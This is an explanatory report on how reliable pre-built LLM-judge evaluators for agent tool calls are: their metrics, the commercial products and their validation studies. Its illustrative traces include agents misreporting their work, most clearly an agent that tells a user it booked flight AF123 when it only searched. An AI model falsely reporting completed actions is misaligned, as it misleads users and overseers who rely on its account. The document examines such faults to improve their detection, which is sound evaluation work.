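# Reliability of pre-built automated evaluators for language model agents in new domains

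## What is a pre-built agent evaluator, and when is it reliable?

A pre-built agent evaluator is a ready-made grader for the work of language model agents, with fixed criteria and usually a fixed prompt. An agent is a language model that acts in steps. It requests an action from outside software, reads the result, and then requests another action or answers the user. Companies run agents in customer support, programming and research, and a busy agent produces far more runs than its owners can read. Software companies and open-source projects therefore offer evaluators that any team can apply to its own agent, such as the catalogue of "managed evaluators" in Langfuse's *AI agent evaluation* guide. The makers of these evaluators cannot have tested them in every setting where customers will use them, so a team that adopts one has to check whether its grades are accurate in the team's own domain,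 meaning its subject, tools, policies, users and typical mistakes.

### One refund, three possible faults

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that the kettle in order 4417 arrived broken and asks for their money back. The shop's agent can call three functions in the shop's software, known as tools: `look_up_order`, `issue_refund` and `issue_store_credit`. Each tool has a schema, a machine-readable description of its name, purpose, parameters and required formats. Developers commonly write schemas in JSON, a plain-text data format, as OpenAI's *Function calling* guide explains. The schema of `issue_refund` requires an order number and an amount.

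The agent first calls `look_up_order` for order 4417. The result lists a kettle at $38 and a toaster at $52. The agent then calls `issue_refund` for $38 on the same order, and the tool returns a confirmation and a processing time of five to ten days. The agent tells the customer that $38 will reach their card within ten days. Most evaluators grade the trace, which is the full record of the run (the customer's message, both tool calls, both results and the final answer). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. In this run, the outcome is whether the shop's database contains a $38 refund.

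This run is sound. Three small changes would each spoil it in a different way.

The agent might call `issue_store_credit` for $38 when the customer asked for money, then truthfully tell the customer that it issued the credit. The arguments are correct and the answer matches the tool's result, but the agent chose the wrong tool. This is an error in tool selection, which covers whether the agent called the right tools and avoided calling any when none was needed.

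Or the agent might call the right tool, `issue_refund`, but with the wrong amount, 90, which is the price of the whole order. Argument validity has a formal part (whether every required value is present and in the right format) and a substantive part (whether each value is correct), and this call fails only the substantive part. OpenAI's strict mode, which forces arguments to follow the schema, would allow the call because 90 is a valid number.

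In the last variant, the agent issues the correct refund and then promises that the money will arrive tomorrow. Both tool calls are correct, but the answer has a grounding fault because no tool result supports that promise.

Grading these separately helps because either can pass when the other fails. If the agent refunds $90 and reports that it refunded $90, a grounding evaluator is correct to pass the answer, even if $90 was the wrong amount. OpenAI describes a similar division as common practice for tool calls, with one grader for the tool's name and another for its arguments.

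### Rules, judge models and references

A rule-based check is ordinary code. *What is AI agent evaluation?*, an IBM explainer by Stryker and Shmueli-Scheuer, lists the errors such code can catch in a tool call: a wrong function name, a missing required parameter, a value of the wrong type, a value outside the permitted set, and a parameter that is not in the schema. The explainer leaves other questions to a judge model, which is a language model prompted to grade another model's output. The judge model checks, for example, whether each value comes from the conversation, an earlier tool result or a documented default, and whether the agent converted units correctly.

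Code-based evaluators are fast, cheap and reproducible, but Anthropic notes that they can reject valid answers that take a form their developers did not foresee. A judge model can grade free text and open-ended tasks, but it costs more, can return different verdicts on the same input, and needs calibration against human graders.

Either kind of grader can work with or without a reference, which is an expected answer or tool sequence that somebody prepared beforehand.

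| | Without a reference | With a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | Do the arguments of `issue_refund` fit its schema? | Does the database now hold one refund of $38 for order 4417? |
| Judge model | Given the request and the order record, was $38 the right amount? | Does the final answer tell the customer the same thing as the expected answer? |

A reference makes grading easier, but it can also penalize valid alternatives. If the reference is the exact sequence of two calls, an agent that sensibly checks the customer's account first will fail. Anthropic advises against such step-by-step comparison for this reason and prefers to grade what the agent produced. The larger difficulty is that live traffic comes without references, since nobody knows in advance what customers will ask. The judge model in a pre-built evaluator for live use must therefore infer the right action from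 the trace, its prompt and its training. How well this works depends heavily on the domain.

### Counting an evaluator's errors

To test an evaluator, people who know the domain read a sample of traces and give their own verdicts. These human labels serve as the standard. Suppose they label 1,000 tool calls and find 50 of them faulty, a fault rate of 5%. Setting their labels against the evaluator's verdicts gives a confusion table, here with invented numbers:

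| | Evaluator flags | Evaluator passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty call | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound call | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Recall is the share of faulty calls that the evaluator flags: 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound calls that it wrongly flags: 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are right: 40 of 135, or about 30%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.43. (Some publications count a pass, rather than a fault, as the event to detect. Their precision and recall then describe something else, and it is worth checking which convention a published figure follows.)

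Raw agreement is the simplest measure and the one that misleads most easily. The evaluator above agrees with the human labels on 895 of 1,000 calls, or 89.5%. An evaluator that passes every call would agree on all 950 sound calls, or 95%, and so would score higher without ever finding a fault.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each verdict:

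kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the evaluator that passes everything, chance agreement is 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. That equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. The working evaluator flags 13.5% of calls and people flag 5%, so by chance both would flag 0.7% of calls and both would pass 82.2%. Chance agreement is therefore 82.9%, and kappa is about 0.39, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

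Kappa has a weakness of its own, which matters for any comparison between domains: it depends on the fault rate. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give a neat demonstration with two veterinarians who examined the eyes of 60 dogs. The two agreed on 53 left eyes, nearly all of them passes, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that passes and fails were about equally common, still with 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77. The same happens to the refund evaluator if it moves to a domain where 30% of calls are faulty and keeps exactly the same recall and false-alarm rate:

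| | Working evaluator, 5% faulty | Working evaluator, 30% faulty | Passes everything, 5% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 89.5% | 87% | 95% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Precision | 30% | 77% | undefined |
| F1 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0 |

Precision more than doubles even though the evaluator has not improved, because precision depends on how common faults are. With fault rate *p*, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, precision equals *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*), so when faults are rare enough, false alarms on the many sound calls outnumber the correct flags. A published precision, F1 or kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the test set's fault rate is reported with it. Recall and the false-alarm rate carry over better to other datasets, though not perfectly.

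### Three meanings of "reliable"

One meaning of reliability is repeatability, where the evaluator returns the same verdict when it grades the same trace again. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call this test–retest reliability and treat it as necessary but insufficient. The evaluator that passes everything is perfectly repeatable, yet it never detects a failure. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, set two conditions for a judge model. Its verdict must stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the graded property, and must change when an edit does. In the refund run, a politer closing sentence should not change the verdict on the arguments, but changing 38 to 90 should reverse it. Rerunning the evaluator on an unchanged trace tests neither condition. As Zhu (2026) points out in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead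 About LLM Judges*, it measures only the randomness in the judge model's output. Even the effect of rewording the judge's prompt needs a separate test.

People also call an evaluator reliable when it agrees with competent humans, which repeated runs alone cannot establish. Zhu insists that measuring how often a judge wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects requires labels that the tester can treat as correct. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) shows why the distinction between consistency and human agreement is useful in practice. A team with bad grades needs to know whether its judge model scores erratically or applies a steady standard that people do not share, because averaging several runs may help with erratic scores but will not correct a steady mistake. Agreement with humans is also a limited test when humans disagree with each other. Anthropic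 defines a good test task as one on which two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict. If two of the shop's supervisors disagree about whether a kettle that broke after 40 days earns a refund, no evaluator can agree with both.

In the most demanding sense, an evaluator is reliable when its grades support the decision somebody wants to base on them. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026), a position paper from Microsoft, gives the example of a refund. An agent's statement that it issued a refund does not prove that the transaction happened, and a trace records only the request and the response. Somebody has to check the ledger afterwards to confirm the refund, and compare it with the customer's identity and the shop's policy to confirm that it was authorised. An evaluator could therefore agree with expert readers of the trace in every case without establishing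 whether the refund happened or was authorised.

This way of thinking comes from educational testing, where Michael Kane argued that validity belongs to the interpretation or use of a score, not to the test itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the argument to machine learning benchmarks, and *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating the maturity of agents, breaks it into four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. For the refund evaluator, these might be that the verdict reflects what is in the trace (scoring), that another judge model or another sample of traces would give much the same verdicts (generalisation), that a good grade means the agent handles real refunds properly (extrapolation), and that this is enough to justify releasing it (decision). If any of these inferences fails, the conclusion is unsupported.

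The invented evaluator above, with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, suits some uses better than others. It is quite good for choosing which traces people should read, because reviewers read 135 calls instead of 1,000 and find 40 of the 50 faults. It looks poor for blocking refunds automatically, since it would stop 95 sound refunds to catch 40 bad ones. If the shop used the share of flagged calls as its fault rate, it would report 13.5% when the true rate is 5%. Statistical correction can reduce this error if the team has suitable human labels.

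### What changes in a new domain

Palia and colleagues use the term evidence transfer for the argument that a result from one configuration is still evidence about another. To make that argument, a team has to identify what has stayed the same, what has changed, and which changes could affect the result. If the shop's evaluator moves to an insurance company, where an agent handles claims, at least six things may differ.

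- The tools and their schemas. The insurer's payment tool may take amounts in cents, so that a call with the amount 38 pays out 38 cents. A check of format alone will pass it.
- Unwritten policies. Every claims handler may know not to pay for water damage before a surveyor has reported, although no prompt, schema or document in the trace mentions the rule. A judge model with only the trace to go on may well pass a premature payment.
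- Vocabulary. To an insurer, a "reserve" is money that the company holds back for an expected claim. A judge model that takes the word to mean a booking may fail a correct call.
- The fault rate. Precision and kappa move with it even when the evaluator errs exactly as often as before on sound and on faulty cases.
- The agent model. A newer model may stop inventing parameters and still choose plausible wrong values, which leaves the evaluator with a harder set of faults than the one its makers tested it on.
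- Who counts as an expert. A customer-service supervisor can label kettle refunds. Claims may need a qualified adjuster, and the supervisor's labels would then be a poor standard for testing the evaluator.

Several of these changes alter the kind of fault as well as the number, and then recall and the false-alarm rate shift too. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that a medical test mostly misclassifies people who are close to the dividing line between ill and well, so its error rates depend on how many such people are in the group. In the paper's hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has 97% recall and a 3% false-alarm rate in a study comparing infected hospital patients with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, but 72% recall and an 8% false-alarm rate in the general population. If one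 patient in ten has an infection, a doctor who trusts the hospital figures will expect a positive result to be right 78% of the time, when the correct figure is 50%. An agent evaluator whose makers tested it on missing parameters and misspelt function names has had a similarly easy set of cases, while most of the faults at the insurer may be reasonable-looking amounts on the wrong claim.

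## What do pre-built evaluators check, and what accuracy do their makers report?

Microsoft Foundry and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore are commercial services for building and running agents. Strands Agents, MLflow and Arize's Phoenix are open-source software that developers install themselves. All five include judge models that grade tool calls without a reference, so a team can apply them to live traffic straight away. The evaluators have similar names but check different things, and their makers have published very different amounts of evidence on the evaluators' accuracy.

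### How the products divide the work

Some products grade the choice of tool and the arguments separately, and others combine them. Microsoft's *Agent evaluators* lists Tool Selection for the choice, Tool Input Accuracy for the arguments, and Tool Call Accuracy for both together. Strands Agents and Phoenix also have separate evaluators for the choice and the arguments. MLflow's *Tool Call Evaluation with Built-in Judges* describes one evaluator that checks whether the tools and arguments are correct and another that checks for redundant calls. Splunk's Tool Selection Quality evaluator queries a judge model several times and returns "true" only if both the tools and the arguments are right. With a combined verdict, the shop in the refund example would see the same "false" whether its agent had issued store credit or refunded $90.

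| Product | Evaluators for tool calls | What the judge model receives | What users can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | Tool Selection, Tool Input Accuracy, Tool Call Accuracy | The query, the agent's messages and calls, the tool definitions | Judge model; threshold on scaled scores |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Tool selection accuracy, tool parameter accuracy | Earlier turns, the available tools, the call | Nothing in the built-in version |
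| Strands Agents | Tool Selection Accuracy, Tool Parameter Accuracy | Earlier turns, the available tools, the call | Judge model and prompt |
| Phoenix | Tool Selection, Tool Invocation | The user's query, the available tools, the calls | Judge model and prompt |
| MLflow | ToolCallCorrectness, ToolCallEfficiency | A trace with at least one tool call | Judge model |

An evaluator meant to check one part of a tool call can also judge another. Arize defines Phoenix's Tool Selection evaluator as a check of the tool alone. But in Arize's tutorial about a travel assistant, an example of a failure shows the judge model accepting the origin and destination of a flight search, then labeling the tool selection incorrect because the dates are in 2023, which is a fault in the arguments.

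An evaluator that grades each tool call in turn also has trouble with calls that the agent should have made but didn't. Strands Agents' *Tool Selection Accuracy Evaluator* includes skipped calls among the errors to look for, but it returns one result per call, and Strands Agents advises users who get an empty result to check that the trace contains tool calls. MLflow's judges also need at least one call. In Phoenix, Arize tells users to enter "No tools called" as the agent's choice when the agent makes no call, which the judge model can then mark incorrect. If an insurer's agent tends to answer from memory when it should look up the policy, how an evaluator handles missing calls could matter more than any published accuracy figure.

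Even within one product, the judge model can receive different evidence depending on the agent framework, so the same evaluator can give verdicts of quite different quality. AgentCore has an evaluator that checks whether an agent loaded a suitable skill, meaning a reusable file of instructions for a task. According to AWS's *Skill evaluators*, some frameworks record the list of skills the agent could have chosen from, and others, including the Claude Agent SDK, do not. Without the list, the evaluator still returns Yes or No, but it judges the chosen skill from the request and the conversation alone.

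### Arguments, answers and thresholds

Foundry's Tool Input Accuracy is the strictest of these evaluators by its documented criteria. It gives a pass only if every parameter of every call meets six criteria. Microsoft names the criteria but barely defines them. For the call to `issue_refund`, they would mean roughly the following.

- Groundedness: the order number and the amount come from the conversation or an earlier tool result, and the agent did not invent them.
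- Type compliance: the amount is a number, not a piece of text.
- Format compliance: the order number follows the prescribed pattern.
- Required parameters: both the order number and the amount are present.
- No unexpected parameters: the agent has not added, say, a `currency` field that the schema lacks.
- Value appropriateness: $38 is a sensible amount for one broken kettle.

"Groundedness" in this list means that the values the agent sends to a tool come from something it has already seen. The grounding of an answer instead concerns what the agent tells the user, such as the promise of money tomorrow in the refund example.

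Strands Agents' *Tool Parameter Accuracy Evaluator* tests only this kind of groundedness. The judge model checks whether each value can be traced back to the conversation, and the stated criteria do not include whether the value fits the schema. This catches invented order numbers but is less effective at catching a real number in the wrong place. The $90 in the faulty refund is the sum of two prices on the order record, so a judge model might accept it as faithful to the record.

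Arize Phoenix's *Tool Invocation* evaluator checks for missing or incorrect values, malformed calls, parameters that the agent made up, and unsafe content such as personal data. It returns a single label, "correct" or "incorrect", covering all of these criteria.

Evaluators that check whether answers are grounded differ mainly in how much of the run they count as support. Phoenix's Faithfulness evaluator compares a response with one block of retrieved text, and Arize suggests joining several documents into a single string where necessary. Arize's *Hallucination* describes a second evaluator that compares the response with the whole conversation, including tool calls and tool results. Agents get most of their facts from tool results, so the second evaluator suits them better unless the team assembles those results into a context block for the first evaluator. AgentCore's evaluator, also called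 Faithfulness, checks whether the "provided context/sources" support the response, according to AWS's *class BuiltinEvaluator*.

When an evaluator scores on a scale, the pass threshold determines which faults make a run fail. In an example from Microsoft's *Evaluate your AI agents (preview) (classic)*, a guide to the older version of Foundry, a user asks about the weather in Seattle, and the agent requests it for both Seattle and London. In the sample output, the run scores 3 out of 5 on Tool Call Accuracy and fails because the threshold is 4. Microsoft's *Agent evaluators (preview) (classic)* lists a default threshold of 3, and any score at or above the threshold passes. The same run would therefore pass under the default, despite the unnecessary London request.

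Strands Agents' *Faithfulness Evaluator* has an even more lenient threshold. It scores responses on five levels from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5, the level for a mixture of supported and unsupported claims, is enough to pass. In one worked example, an answer correctly reports a search result about the Python programming language but adds, without support, that Python is the fastest language. This answer scores 0.5 and passes. A correct refund notice with an invented delivery date is the same kind of mixture.

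### A flight that nobody booked

Microsoft's current documentation includes a short trace to illustrate the input format. Microsoft gives no verdicts on the trace, but it contains two faults that show which evaluator checks what. A user asks a travel booking agent to "Book a flight to Paris for next Monday". The only tool listed is `search_flights`. The agent calls it with the destination "Paris" and the date "next Monday", and it returns flight AF123 at 9:00 AM. The agent then tells the user it has booked flight AF123.

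The travel date is wrong because the schema requires YYYY-MM-DD format. Tool Input Accuracy should catch this error under format compliance. Ordinary schema validation would miss it, since the parameter's type is string and the required format appears only in the written description. Strands Agents' parameter evaluator doesn't cover this error either, because the value comes word for word from the user.

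To put the date in the correct format, the agent would have to guess, because the trace doesn't include the current date. The same problem occurred in Arize's travel tutorial. A user wanted a hotel in Kyoto "for this weekend", the assistant filled in specific dates, and Phoenix's Tool Invocation evaluator flagged them as an ungrounded assumption. An agent without access to the current date can therefore fail on format if it repeats the user's words, or on groundedness if it converts them to specific dates. Arize solved this by giving the assistant a tool that returns the current date.

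Tool Output Utilization, which checks whether the agent used tool results correctly in its answer, should catch the false claim of a booking, and so should Foundry's Groundedness evaluator. Task Completion should also fail the run, because the user asked for a booking and didn't get one. Tool Selection should probably pass it, since searching is a sensible first step and the agent had no booking tool. Tool Call Success checks only for technical errors, and the search ran without one.

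In Phoenix, the claim could be checked by Hallucination or by Completeness, which tests whether the agent fulfilled each request or merely acknowledged it. In Strands Agents, Faithfulness would check it, and the result would again depend on the threshold. The trace supports the flight number, destination and departure time, so the judge model might rate the answer as mixed, in which case the false booking claim would pass.

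All of this assumes that the judge model receives the tool calls. Microsoft also accepts the query and response as plain text. Its example of that format is nearly the same exchange, in which a user requests a flight to Paris and the agent answers that it has booked one. No evaluator can tell from that text alone whether the agent really booked the flight.

### What an F1 of 85% leaves out

Arize's *SDK Eval Metrics* makes the strongest accuracy claim for any of these products. Arize tests all of Phoenix's judge-model templates on "golden datasets" (examples with trusted labels) and reports an F1 of 85% or higher. The document does not specify which datasets Arize used or whether the positive class is faulty cases or sound ones.

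Older material gives some idea of what such datasets have contained. Arize's *Use Phoenix Evaluators* sets a lower target, an F1 of 70–85%, and lists public datasets for each template, such as WikiQA for question answering and WikiToxic for toxicity. The list has no entry for tool calls. A copy of a Phoenix benchmark notebook on Glama uses data from HaluEval, a public dataset for detecting invented answers, for the hallucination template. Arize's *Agent Tool Selection* reports a test of a separate tool-selection template on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark of function calls, to which Arize added some incorrect examples.

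Phoenix's current tool evaluators are newer; Arize released them in January 2026 (*Tool Selection and Tool Invocation Evaluators*, 2026). If Arize tested them in a similar way, the 85% figure describes performance on public benchmark tasks with some planted faults. Those faults may be much easier to spot than a reasonable-looking payment on the wrong insurance claim.

Even if the faults were realistic, the figure would be hard to use, because F1 depends on how common faults are and which class counts as positive. Suppose an evaluator has 85% recall and a 15% false-alarm rate, and half of the calls in its test set are faulty. Its F1 is 0.85. A team then runs it on 10,000 live calls, of which 5% are faulty. The evaluator flags 425 of the 500 faulty calls and 1,425 of the 9,500 correct ones. Only 23% of its flags are right, and F1 on faults drops to 0.36. If the team instead treats "correct"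 as the positive class, as some publications do, the same verdicts give an F1 of 0.92.

Very different evaluators can also have the same score. All three in the next table have an F1 of 0.85 for detecting faults on a test set where half the items are faulty.

| | Cautious | Balanced | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on faults | 100% | 85% | 74% |
| False-alarm rate | 35% | 15% | 0% |
| F1 on faults, half of calls faulty | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
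| Precision on faults, 5% of calls faulty | 13% | 23% | 100% |
| F1 on faults, 5% of calls faulty | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| F1 with "correct" as positive, 5% of calls faulty | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

A buyer cannot tell from an F1 of 85% which kinds of errors an evaluator makes. One evaluator with that score might raise more false alarms than a small team can handle, while another might raise few and be easy to use but miss a quarter of the faults.

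The choice of positive class matters most when the test set contains few faults. If "correct" is the positive class and at least about 74% of the test calls are sound, an evaluator that passes every call has an F1 of at least 0.85. Phoenix's templates surely catch some faults, but readers can't confirm this from the published 85% without knowing the positive class and the fault rate.

The kinds of errors an evaluator makes can depend heavily on the judge model. Arize's *When To Use Hallucination Eval Template* reports early results with precision of 0.93 and recall of 0.72 for GPT-4, and precision of 0.80 and recall of 0.95 for Claude 2. Their F1 scores are close, at 0.82 and 0.87, but GPT-4 missed 28% of the positive cases and Claude 2 missed 5%. PaLM 2 had perfect precision and recall of 0.44. These models are long obsolete, but the template's users still choose their own judge model, and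 an F1 score measured with one model is weak evidence of how another will perform.

### Microsoft's test on map queries

*Evaluating AI Agents* (kaiqi, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, compares four evaluators with human labels on 600 synthetic conversations with 3,378 turns. The agents answered questions about weather, distances and coordinates using ten Azure Maps functions. The researchers wrote three system prompts to produce excellent, average and bad agents, simulated both clear and vague users, and scripted six scenarios. Five judge models from the GPT-4 family and a panel of seven human experts graded the results with the same rubrics.

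The experts agreed with each other on 89–93% of pass/fail verdicts. For Tool Call Accuracy, the best judge models came close to that level, which is good evidence that the evaluator works on this kind of task. Intent Resolution, which checks whether the agent understood what the user wanted, agreed with the experts on only 66.0% of verdicts in its first version and 75.7% in its second.

kaiqi presents the second version as an improvement, and on F1 it is, with 72.7% against 69.7%. Precision rose from 61.6% to 90.5%, but recall fell from 83.3% to 62.2%. The post does not specify the positive class. If it is "fail", the new version misses 38% of the faults that experts found, when the old one missed 17%, and a team that relies on the evaluator to find faults would be worse off after the upgrade.

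The study also ran Intent Resolution 100 times on one unchanged input. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the score was 3 in 40 runs and 4 in the other 60. All 100 runs pass at a threshold of 3, but 40 would fail at a threshold of 4.

The good result on tool calls is encouraging for other domains, but the test was narrow. A question about the distance from Rome to Kinshasa has one right answer and an obvious function to call, and some of the faults came from agents with deliberately bad instructions. An AI agent handling insurance may have to choose between several plausible tools. The product may also have changed since the study, in which Tool Call Accuracy gave mostly binary verdicts. Microsoft now documents a score from 1 to 5 and recommends gpt-5-mini as the judge, a model the study did not include.

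### Snowflake's test on public traces

Snowflake, which sells a data platform, has released a more detailed validation. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of judge models that each grade one aspect of an agent's work. One grades tool selection. Another, called Tool Calling, grades the arguments the agent passes to a tool, whether the conditions for the call are met, and whether the agent interprets the output correctly. The researchers tested the judges on TRAIL, a public dataset of agent traces in which experts have marked the errors.

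The main test set has 59 traces of a web research agent, with 281 marked errors. The Tool Selection judge caught 97% of the errors of its type, with a precision of 65%. The Tool Calling judge also caught 97% of the errors of its type, with a precision of 88% and an F1 of 0.92. Together, the specialised judges found 95% of all the marked errors, compared with at most 55% for a single judge model with one general prompt.

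The precision figures may not measure how often a judge would flag a sound call, which matters because most calls in live traffic are sound. Jia and colleagues think the true precision is higher than reported, because the judges flagged some real errors that the experts had missed. But the published accuracy of each of the six judges can be reproduced only if the total is the 281 marked errors. Of these, 104 concern tool selection. The Tool Selection judge caught 101 of them, but it also flagged about 55 errors of other kinds and correctly left the remaining 122 unflagged. That gives (101 + 122) / 281 = 79.4%, exactly the published accuracy. On this reading, the count includes no sound steps, and a "false positive" is a real error assigned to the wrong category.

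The paper also directly compares generic and adapted prompts. On traces of a coding agent, the Tool Calling judge caught 70.8% of errors with a generic prompt that only defined the criterion. Using instructions that the researchers had customised by hand lowered the detection rate to 55.5%. Optimising the generic prompt with GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts automatically, raised it from 70.8% to 84.7%. Developing the optimised version still required human effort, because it used a dataset in which experts had already marked the errors. The coding test set was small, with 16 traces and 126 errors.

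In that comparison, a language model checked whether the judges had found each error, and it counted fewer errors as found than human reviewers did. For the same Tool Calling prompt on the research traces, the judge found 96.9% of the errors according to the human reviewers but 78.6% according to the model. The percentages for the coding agent are therefore useful for ranking the three prompts, but they can't be compared directly with the 97% from the human review.

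Jia and colleagues included only 17 traces from one commercial agent, Snowflake's own data analyst. On a three-point scale, the logical consistency judge matched human scores on 13 traces and the efficiency judge on 15. This test did not include the judges for tool selection and tool calling, so the paper's evidence on those two comes entirely from public benchmark tasks.

### Limits that the makers state themselves

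AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes less about accuracy. AWS's *Third-party evaluators* describes AgentCore's own evaluators as "tested and benchmarked for performance" but gives no figures. AgentCore also hosts evaluators from two open-source libraries, DeepEval and AutoEval, and AWS explicitly makes no claims about their quality. One of these evaluators, which grades an agent's choice of tools and arguments, is offered in the same menu as AWS's own.

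AWS's *Built-in evaluators* says that users cannot change the judge models or prompts of AgentCore's built-in evaluators. AWS's *Evaluators* gives consistency and reliability as the reasons for this restriction, but says that AWS itself will change the evaluators to "continue improving their quality". All customers therefore use the same evaluator at any given moment, but it may change between, for example, March and June. If the share of failed runs rises between those months, the agent may have got worse or the evaluator may have become stricter, and a team can distinguish the two only by grading a fixed set of old traces again.

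AgentCore customers can keep the judge model constant by running a built-in evaluator's prompt on a model they choose, but AWS warns that it does not validate the chosen model for each evaluator. AWS presents the built-in evaluators as a solution for common needs. For domain-specific requirements, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026) directs customers to custom evaluators, and AWS's documentation mentions healthcare and finance as examples.

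Microsoft advises against using five Foundry evaluators (Tool Call Accuracy, Tool Input Accuracy, Tool Output Utilization, Tool Call Success and Groundedness) if the conversation includes calls to any of seven tools. Five of these tools search the web or a company's documents (Web Search, two Bing tools, SharePoint Grounding and Azure AI Search), and the other two are Fabric Data Agent and Code Interpreter. The advice therefore rules out Foundry's grounding checks for many of the agents whose answers most need them. Microsoft does not list Tool Selection among the evaluators to avoid, and the evaluators fully support functions that a team defines itself.

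In the older version of Foundry, Tool Call Accuracy returns "pass" when an agent uses an unsupported tool, with an explanation that it could not evaluate the call. Microsoft chose this so that users can filter such cases out, but a team that only counts passes will record unevaluated calls as correct.

Arize takes the opposite approach to AWS and urges users to edit its templates. In the travel tutorial, for example, the assistant answered 30 queries and the Tool Selection evaluator passed every one, yet only 36% of the results matched the expected calls. The most common problem was that the assistant searched for dates in 2023 when the year was 2025. Phoenix's default Tool Invocation evaluator did not catch this, although "correct values" are among its criteria, because the judge model's prompt did not include the current year. After Arize added the year to the prompt, the evaluator caught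 cases it had missed.

Not every mismatch was the assistant's fault. One user wanted a hotel near Charles de Gaulle airport. The expected call gave Paris as the city, but the assistant entered the airport, which is arguably closer to the request. Arize recommended loosening the evaluator for that case. Both corrections required someone who knew the right answers to read the failures one by one. They also changed the evaluator, so the F1 of 85% that Arize reported for the original template doesn't apply to the edited one.

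## How well do language models judge tool choice and arguments?

The validations by Microsoft and Snowflake each cover one maker's judges on a narrow range of tasks. Other researchers have tested judge models on tool calls more widely, but with their own prompts instead of the commercial templates, so their results are better evidence about the models inside pre-built evaluators than about any particular product. Judge models often recognise a wrong tool or a wrong value when they can compare it with a correct one. They are much less dependable when they see a single call and the evidence for its arguments is missing or indirect. Some published scores are also misleadingly high for judges that approve nearly everything.

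### Scoring a judge against a rule

In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested judge models at ServiceNow, a business software company. They generated 3,808 synthetic workflows in 15 business domains, such as contract management and energy grid operations. Each workflow offers 8 to 19 tools, and a correct plan uses two to five of them. Every request has an easy, a medium and a hard wording, and the harder ones are vaguer about values and intentions. Five agent models, from the small SmolLM3-3B to GPT-5.4, planned the tool calls. Six judge models then graded each plan twice, with and without the correct plan as a reference.

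A judge gives each plan four scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. A program calculates the same four scores by fixed rules, and the test measures how closely the judge's scores match the program's. Suppose an insurer's agent should call tools to look up a claim, check the coverage and issue the payment. It makes the first and last calls with the right argument names but skips the coverage check.

| Score | Rule | Result for A, C |
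|---|---|---|
| Tool selection | 1 − (missing tools + extra tools) / expected tools, but never below 0 | 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 |
| Parameter structure | For each call, 1 if the argument names match the reference, 0.5 if there are extra names, 0 if any are missing or the tool is not in the reference; then the average | 1 |
| Sequence | Share of the expected positions that hold the right tool | 1/3 = 0.33 |
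| Query coverage | Share of the expected tools that the agent called | 2/3 = 0.67 |

The judge's alignment on one plan is the average closeness over the four scores:

alignment = 100 × average of (1 − |rule-based score − judge's score|)

A judge that gives this plan full marks is off by 0.33, 0, 0.67 and 0.33, so its alignment is 67%, even though it approved a payment without a coverage check. The three-step scale keeps even a careful judge below 100%. The closest it can get to each of the three imperfect scores is 0.5, which gives an alignment of 87.5%.

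Verma and colleagues note that a judge whose scores are unrelated to the plans would average 50% alignment. A judge that ignores the plans and always gives 1 is a more demanding baseline. Its closeness to each rule-based score equals that score, so its alignment equals the agent's accuracy. For example, if an agent's plans average 85% by the rules, this judge is 85% aligned.

### A ceiling made mostly of approvals

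Verma and colleagues' main result is that all six judges, whatever their size, converge on 77–82% alignment for hard requests without a reference. They call this a structural ceiling, caused mainly by task difficulty. Their detailed results don't fit this range very well. Individual figures run from 69.0% to 84.6%, depending mostly on which agent made the plans, and all six judges fall within 77–82% for only two of the five agents.

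| Agent model, hard requests | Agent's own accuracy | Six judges, no reference | Average of the six | Average with a stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.5% | 83.3–84.6% | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.0% | 81.1–81.7% | 81.4% | 82.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 75.9–79.0% | 77.2% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 78.4–81.2% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.5% | 69.0–73.3% | 70.6% | 76.2% |

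The second column also shows the alignment that a judge would have if it approved everything. Six judge models did no better than this on the plans of Llama 3.3 70B, and beat it by 1.4 to 6.6 points on the other agents' plans. The smallest of these leads may come from how the results were averaged, since weighting the workflow types differently can shift the figures by up to 1.5 points. The bands are therefore fairly close to the agents' accuracy, but not equal to it.

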